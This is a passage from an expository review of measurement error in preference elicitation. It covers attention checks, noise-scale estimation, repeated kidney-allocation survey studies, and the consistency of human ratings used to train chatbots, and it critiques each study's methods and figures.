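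A researcher can detect a bias that grows during a survey by randomly assigning people to a short or a long version. In the earlier example where bias grew by 0.02 with each question, the averages from 10 and 20 questions would differ by 0.2. If true preferences have a variance of 1 across people and each version has 200 respondents, the standard error of that difference is about 0.1, so the researcher would only just detect it. Randomising the question order gives a similar test within one survey, because the same pair comes early for some people and late for others.

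Neither comparison can detect a bias that is present from the first question. If everyone misreads a term from the start, the short and long versions will be equally wrong. If the answers change, the researcher still has to work out whether people were getting tired or learning what they wanted.

### Attention checks

Someone who lapses on a fifth of all questions will fail a two-option attention check only one time in ten, because half of her lapses produce the right answer by luck. She has a 73 per cent chance of passing three such checks, so passing is weak evidence that someone read every question.

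A respondent who decides by a single attribute will pass any check in which one option is worse on every attribute. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent ratings persisted among people who had passed attention checks, as King and colleagues had found in political surveys. Failed checks can show that lapses are common, but a survey in which nearly everyone passes may still contain a lot of elicitation error.

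### Estimating the noise scale

A researcher can also estimate how noisy the answers are using only the main survey's questions. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) does this for choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $100,000. Chen and Liu assume that more money is never worse and that each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before, but they don't assume a particular formula for the value of money. They set the value of no prize to 0 and the value of $100,000 to 1, and express the noise scale in the same units. They estimate the values and the noise scale together by maximum likelihood.

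They also prove how quickly the error falls. If the lotteries are varied enough, one part of the error is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of prize amounts whose value the researcher estimates. Another part is proportional to √(N/K), where K is the number of choices. To halve both parts, she would have to double N and collect eight times as many choices.

Chen and Liu tested the method on a simulated person with a noise scale of 10. As the number of choices rose from 50 to 5,000, the error fell towards zero when they estimated the scale but barely changed when they fixed it at 1 or 100.

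This contrast is partly built into the test. Chen and Liu measure the error in the ratio of value to noise scale, because choices alone can't separate the two. For the top prize, the true ratio is 1/10. Fixing the noise scale at 1 sets the ratio to 1, so it is wrong by 0.9 however many choices the person makes. The simulated person is also implausibly erratic, and would choose a certain $100,000 over nothing only about 52 per cent of the time. Chen and Liu cite evidence that real people repeat 75 to 85 per cent of their choices between lotteries. The simulation gives a good reason not to guess the noise scale, but it can't show how well the method would work with real people.

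A large estimated noise scale doesn't prove that someone answers erratically, either. Suppose a person always chooses the riskier of two lotteries with the same average prize. The model assumes that nobody likes risk, so it can't explain these choices as a preference. Chen and Liu's results imply that the best-fitting noise scale would be infinite, as if the person had been tossing a coin. Yet the person would give the same answers every time the researcher repeated the questions.

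The opposite mistake is also possible. Someone who finds the lotteries confusing might always pick the one with the better chance of winning anything, whatever the size of the prize. Because the model has no term for a stable bias, it would treat this shortcut as a preference, estimating that the person is extremely averse to risk and that their choices contain almost no noise.

### Predicting later behaviour

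Behaviour outside the survey is the best check on a stable bias, because a person's habits of answering questions are less likely to affect it. It can also test a model of the errors. Belzil and Jagelka estimated students' effort from their lottery choices, and found that these estimates also predicted performance on an international achievement test. This suggests that the estimates reflected real differences in effort, rather than unusual attitudes to risk misread as carelessness.

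A researcher can also see how much predictions improve as she adds answers. Suppose true preferences have a variance of 1, a single answer has a noise variance of 4, and the true preference correlates with some later behaviour at 0.5. The estimated preference should then correlate with that behaviour at 0.35 after 4 answers, 0.45 after 16 and 0.49 after 64. If the observed correlation rises like this, noise was the main problem. If it levels off early or falls, as it did in some tests by Li and colleagues, the later answers probably contain errors that don't average out.

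A correlation can't reveal a bias that everyone shares. If everyone understates what they would pay for a concert ticket by $10, their answers will correlate just as strongly with who buys one. To detect the bias, the researcher would have to predict how many people will buy at a given price and compare that with how many do.

Behaviour depends on income, habit and opportunity as well as preferences, so an accurate measurement of preferences can still predict behaviour poorly. A person may smoke every day while sincerely preferring not to. For many moral questions, there is no later behaviour to predict. Hardly anyone who takes the kidney survey, for example, will ever have to allocate a kidney.

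## Moral judgments and human feedback for AI

Researchers who study moral preferences have no later behaviour to check answers against, so they mostly ask people the same questions again and see whether the answers change. Two studies did this with choices between kidney patients. A third looked for contradictions in the ratings that developers use to train AI systems.

### Ten sessions of kidney decisions

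In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues gave people the kidney survey in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed only people who gave at least 300 answers, which were 19 of the 30 recruited for the first study and 52 of the 82 recruited for the second. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of these appeared in every session (twice per session in the second study), with the patients and features in a new order each time. They designed three of the six to have an obvious answer and three to divide people.

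In the second study, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on the obvious pairs, but only 86 to 88 per cent on the divisive ones. Of the 52 participants, 47 changed their answer on at least one of the six pairs. The abstract reports instability of 10 to 18 per cent on the divisive pairs, but the published tables for the two studies show 10 to 14 per cent.

The error rate of 1 per cent on the obvious pairs implies that participants answered without reading about 2 per cent of the time. That could explain only about one of the 12 to 14 percentage points of instability on the divisive pairs. But the low error rate doesn't rule out that participants used simplifying rules, because in two of the three obvious pairs every difference favoured the same patient.

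Accidental selections were probably rare as well. After each choice in the second study, a window showed which patient was about to get the kidney and let the participant go back. On the repeated pairs, participants went back less than 2 per cent of the time.

Haste doesn't explain the changes either. On the divisive pairs, answers that departed from a participant's usual choice took a median of 8 seconds, compared with 6 for the others, as the earlier model of response times predicts for close decisions. Leaving out answers that took less than 9 seconds barely changed the average stability.

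Boerstler and colleagues tested closeness more directly. They fitted weights to each participant's choices and used them to score the two patients in each pair. On the divisive pairs, participants answered more consistently when the scores were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. The number of differences between the patients seemed to matter much less. In one of the obvious pairs, the patients differed on all five features, as they did in the divisive pairs, and participants still gave their usual answer 99 per cent of the time.

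The correlation is partly built in, however, because the researchers fitted the weights to all of a participant's answers, including those to the repeated pairs. If a participant split her answers to one of these pairs evenly, the fitted scores of those two patients would move closer together.

### Drift over several sessions

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided this circularity by fitting the weights only to pairs they did not repeat. They still found that people changed their answers more often on close pairs. However, in their measure, erratic answers shrink the fitted weights, which makes every pair look close. Boerstler and colleagues had dealt with this problem by rescaling each participant's weights to the same overall size. Each study therefore addresses a weakness in the other, and together they make a fairly good case that close decisions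 are less stable.

The 2025 study was also much larger. Of its 1,410 participants, the researchers analysed the 404 who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks in them. Sessions were about two days apart, patients had eight features, and each session showed the same six pairs twice. People departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. On this measure, someone tossing a coin would do so only 34 to 38 per cent of the time over six to ten repetitions, so on the hardest pairs the average person departed from their usual answer more than half as often as someone guessing.

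Even the lowest of these rates is several times the rate Boerstler and colleagues found on their obvious pairs. The easiest pairs in the 2025 study were harder than those pairs, because one of the eight features always favoured the other patient. Its participants may also have been less careful, since Boerstler and colleagues accepted only people with approval ratings of at least 98 per cent on earlier online tasks.

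Keswani and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and measured how often a person's models from two sessions would pick the same patient, after allowing for chance agreement. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. Random error alone would not produce this decline, because it would make neighbouring sessions differ as much as distant ones, so some people's way of choosing probably drifted. The researchers split the participants into four groups at the median of each kind of stability.

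| Answers to repeated pairs | Models fitted to each session | People | What changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features, but changed their weights |

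The changing weights in the last row are weaker evidence of drift than they seem. The researchers measured change by adding up the differences between successive sessions, so the total can only grow. A person with fixed weights who answered erratically would also appear to drift further with every session.

Next, the researchers trained three kinds of AI model to predict people's choices. The error rate was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the group unstable on both measures than for the group stable on both. Some of this gap is unavoidable. If a person departs from her usual answer 15 per cent of the time, even a perfect model of her preferences would mispredict 15 per cent of her answers. A higher error rate therefore doesn't prove that the AI learned the wrong preferences.

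A second test gives better evidence of drift. The researchers trained a model on one session and checked its predictions for later ones. For the group that was unstable on both measures, the model made more mistakes the further ahead it had to predict. This was clear for three of the four sessions they trained on.

### A tired answer or a change of mind

The people with the most stable answers gradually relied on fewer features. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could be mental fatigue, with people saving effort by considering only what matters most to them. But people may also start with a complicated view and simplify it as they work out what they think. We can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone, because a tired person and a person who has made up her mind could give the same answers.

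Suppose an AI system that allocates kidneys learns from a respondent who treats one dependent as equal to two years of waiting in her first session and four years in her last. The system must choose between a patient with one more dependent and a patient who has waited three years longer. If it learned from the first session, it would give the kidney to the patient who has waited longer, and if it learned from the last, to the one with the extra dependent. The developer should rely on the early answers if the respondent was tired by the end, but on the later ones if she had thought the matter through. Averaging the sessions would make one dependent equal to three years and produce a tie, which was not her view in either session.

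Developers have methods for giving recent choices more weight and methods for handling noisy answers. Keswani and colleagues note that each suits a different kind of change, so a developer has to know why people's answers changed before choosing one.

Response stability doesn't help here because it ignores the order of the answers. Someone who picks patient A in the first five sessions and patient B in the last five has a stability of 50 per cent, and so does someone who alternates. The first pattern looks much more like a change of mind. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would give five of one answer followed by five of the other only about once in 500 tries.

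Timing can also help distinguish tiredness from a change of mind. Tiredness from a 22-minute session should wear off in two days, so a tired respondent should go back to weighing several features at the start of the next session. A change of mind should persist, but boredom with the whole study might too, so a researcher would still want to ask people why they changed.

Keswani and colleagues asked the participants who finished all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. The reported importance differed most from the fitted models in the groups with stable answers, probably because these people used few features but said that more features mattered. Their consistent answers may therefore have left out things they cared about. The evidence is weak, since the difference between groups was only borderline significant and the participants' rankings of the features showed no such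 pattern.

### Contradictions in ratings of AI

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a chatbot's replies, the developer trains a second model to predict those judgments, and the chatbot learns to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Errors in the human judgments can therefore affect the finished chatbot.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two sets of such ratings. In PRISM, people scored replies from chatbots. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Most of the requests were borderline, selected from a generated set that ranged from harmless to clearly dangerous.

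In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged 25 of the 44 cases to be non-attitudes, meaning answers with no preference behind them, and 14 to be constructed preferences, meaning preferences formed on the spot. They attributed four to misreading or confusion about the task, and only one to a genuine but unsettled view.

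The researchers had picked these cases for their large differences, so the cases can't show how often people contradict themselves. The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' view of the content. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classed all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. But someone might score a stock reply differently depending on what else the chatbot had said.

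The overall rate of contradiction in PRISM is unclear. The main table reports large differences in 20 per cent of 683 similar pairs, while an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold reports them in 55 per cent of nearly 44,000 such pairs.

Nobody in the harm study rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar requests. They judged that three pairs of requests differed only in wording. For these pairs, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent. One person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. However, the average ratings of those two requests were 80 and 65, so many people may have seen a real difference between them.

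### Whether filtering removes errors or opinions

Ghafouri and colleagues then calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of her ratings

Each random set has as many ratings as the theme. A ratio well below 1 means that she rates requests on the same theme more alike than requests in general, which the researchers treat as a sign of stable preferences. They treat a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

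People with below-median ratios (the more consistent half) gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than people with above-median ratios. The abstract describes this gap as the shift caused by filtering out inconsistent people, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only half the gap, or about 7 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6 per cent of cases. According to an appendix, 17 verdicts changed when they used only the more consistent people, and 11 when they used only the less consistent ones. They do not explain how they calculated the 18.6 per cent. It may combine the two comparisons, since the 17 changes alone would be 11 per cent of the 150 requests and all 28 would be 18.7 per cent.

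Some verdicts would change even if a researcher removed people at random. If 52 of 100 people consider a request harmful, more than a quarter of random samples of 50 of them will have a majority who don't. The paper doesn't compare its filter with random removal, so we can't tell how many verdicts changed because the people removed were less consistent.

A more basic problem with the ratio is that it measures how much a person's ratings vary between different requests. The two annotators in this table never contradict themselves.

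| | Strict annotator | Permissive annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Five requests about self-harm, mildest first | 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 | 0, 10, 30, 70, 100 |
| Five requests about money, mildest first | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 0, 0, 0, 10, 20 |
| Average rating | 65 | 24 |
| Inconsistency ratio for self-harm | 0.08 | 1.5 |

Both annotators rate more severe requests at least as high as milder ones. The strict annotator thinks almost anything about self-harm is dangerous, while the permissive one objects only to the worst requests. The filter would keep the strict annotator and could remove the permissive one, which would raise the average harm rating even though neither had made a mistake. In the real data, a high ratio is also associated with low harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias in unstable judgments, but it could equally be a difference of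 opinion.

Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal annotators gave lower harm ratings, which suggests that a filter favouring strict raters could also favour some social groups. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predicted the inconsistency ratio, so the filter is less likely to remove a particular group. It could still remove a particular opinion. In Li and colleagues' study, personal traits explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, and most of the variation came from the requests themselves, so people with similar backgrounds could easily disagree about what is harmful.

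Having people rate some requests more than once would better show whether the filter removes opinions or error. If permissive people rated repeated requests as consistently as strict people did, the filter would be removing opinions, but if their ratings of the same request varied much more, it would be removing at least some error. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of the items would add only about 5 per cent to the cost of collecting ratings. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering people this way improves the trained system.

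### When there was no preference beforehand

An answer contains elicitation error only if the respondent had a preference that the answer failed to express, and she may not have had one. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this objection through sixty years of research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their answers to the same questions at another time, as if many had answered at random. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the reversals between choices and prices mentioned earlier. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time.

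If this is right, improving the question could not bring the answer closer to what the respondent already preferred. Estimation error would remain, because a researcher could still be wrong about how the respondent would answer the next question.

The kidney studies only partly support the objection. Participants almost never changed their answers on the obvious pairs, so they evidently had settled views about which factors count in a patient's favour, but they may not have decided how to weigh those factors against each other.

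People change their answers on close pairs, but this doesn't tell us whether they have fixed weights and some random noise or make up new weights each time. A respondent with fixed weights and noise will mostly change her answers when the patients are nearly tied, and one who makes up new weights will also change hers mostly when the patients' features conflict.

A researcher could test this with two pairs of patients that are equally close in overall priority. Suppose a respondent values one dependent as much as two years of waiting. In the first pair, one patient has one more dependent but has waited one year less, so the gap between the patients is worth one year of waiting. In the second pair, one patient has three more dependents but has waited five years less, which leaves the same gap. If the respondent's weights are fixed and her noise is constant, she should answer both pairs equally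 consistently. If she makes up her weights each time, she should be less consistent on the second pair, where the patients differ more on each feature.

### Choosing a target when answers vary

A researcher could respond to the objection by treating the variation as part of the preference. On this view, a respondent who picks patient A 75 per cent of the time has a weak preference for A, even if she made it up during the survey, and an AI system could learn the 75 per cent. But the figure depends on how the researcher asks. Suppose she picks A 90 per cent of the time when dependents are listed first and 60 per cent when waiting time is. Randomising the order would give 75 per cent, but listing dependents first four times out of five would give 84.

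Ghafouri and colleagues accept this approach only for preferences that people construct from real considerations. Boerstler and colleagues add that even if a respondent is indifferent between two kidney patients, the patients themselves care which of them is chosen.

Another option is to define the target as a considered judgment, meaning what the respondent would choose with enough information and time to reflect. Hasty answers then count as elicitation error again, and so do consistent answers that ignore something she would care about if she stopped to think. But the researcher has to decide what information to provide and how long people should reflect, and those choices may affect the result.

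Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, worry about "correcting" people's answers for habits or biases. This requires a model in which the habit or bias hides people's true values, and they ask whether those values correspond to anything real. They also warn that a correction could remove valuable information, and that someone might deliberately use it to get rid of inconvenient feedback.

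The harm ratings suggest that this could easily happen. A developer who wanted a more cautious chatbot could remove people with high inconsistency ratios, while one who wanted a more permissive chatbot could remove people who barely distinguish mild requests from severe ones, and either could call it quality control. Such a filter would be harder to abuse if developers had to choose it before seeing the ratings and publish the results with and without it.

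A researcher can also report how the results depend on the procedure, without claiming that there is a single preference behind the answers. She might say that people treated a dependent as equal to two years of waiting when dependents came first, and to one year when waiting time came first. Hey and his co-authors similarly advise using a measured preference only in the setting where it was measured. Such a report is probably the most honest summary when answers vary a lot, but a hospital still has to give the kidney to someone, so somebody has to decide which procedure's results to use.

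Many developers and researchers don't say which target they mean. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute.

### How much of the instability is estimation error

Even with a clear target, a researcher would need to know how much of the apparent change in people's preferences comes from having too few answers. None of these studies set out to measure this, but Boerstler and colleagues included a useful comparison. They fitted a model to each session's answers, used it to predict every possible choice between two patients, and checked how often the models from different sessions agreed. They then did the same for a simulated respondent who followed a fixed rule. The table shows the second study's results for two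 kinds of model.

| Models compared | Agreement, random forest | Agreement, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Different sessions of the same participant | 80% | 83% |
| Different sessions of the simulated respondent | 89% | 89% |
| Different participants | 73% | 78% |

Models fitted to the simulated respondent's answers disagreed about 11 per cent of the time, even though she never changed her mind or made a mistake. This disagreement is estimation error, and it is more than half as large as the disagreement between models of real participants, which was 17 to 20 per cent. A researcher who attributed all the disagreement between sessions to changing preferences would greatly overstate how much people had changed.

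This is only a rough guide, because the simulated respondent compared the patients on one feature at a time, in a fixed order. Real participants may have used rules that were easier or harder for the models to learn. The comparison also does not detect errors that the models make in every session. If a participant cares only whether a patient has any dependents, logistic regression will misrepresent her preferences in the same way each time, so its models may make similar predictions even though they are all wrong about her preferences.

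Estimation error may also explain why participants seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with other people. The researchers fitted the models in the last row to all of each participant's sessions, but fitted those in the first row to a single session of about 60 answers. With equal amounts of data, the difference would probably have been larger.

Keswani and colleagues had more participants but compared their session models only with chance agreement, not with a consistent respondent. They could estimate the effect of limited data by fitting models to 60, 120 and 240 of one person's answers and checking how much the predictions improved. If the answers were independent and the person's preferences stayed the same, ten sessions instead of one would cut the random error by about two-thirds. But if the person had misread "years waiting" the same way in all ten sessions, the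 extra answers would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong weight.
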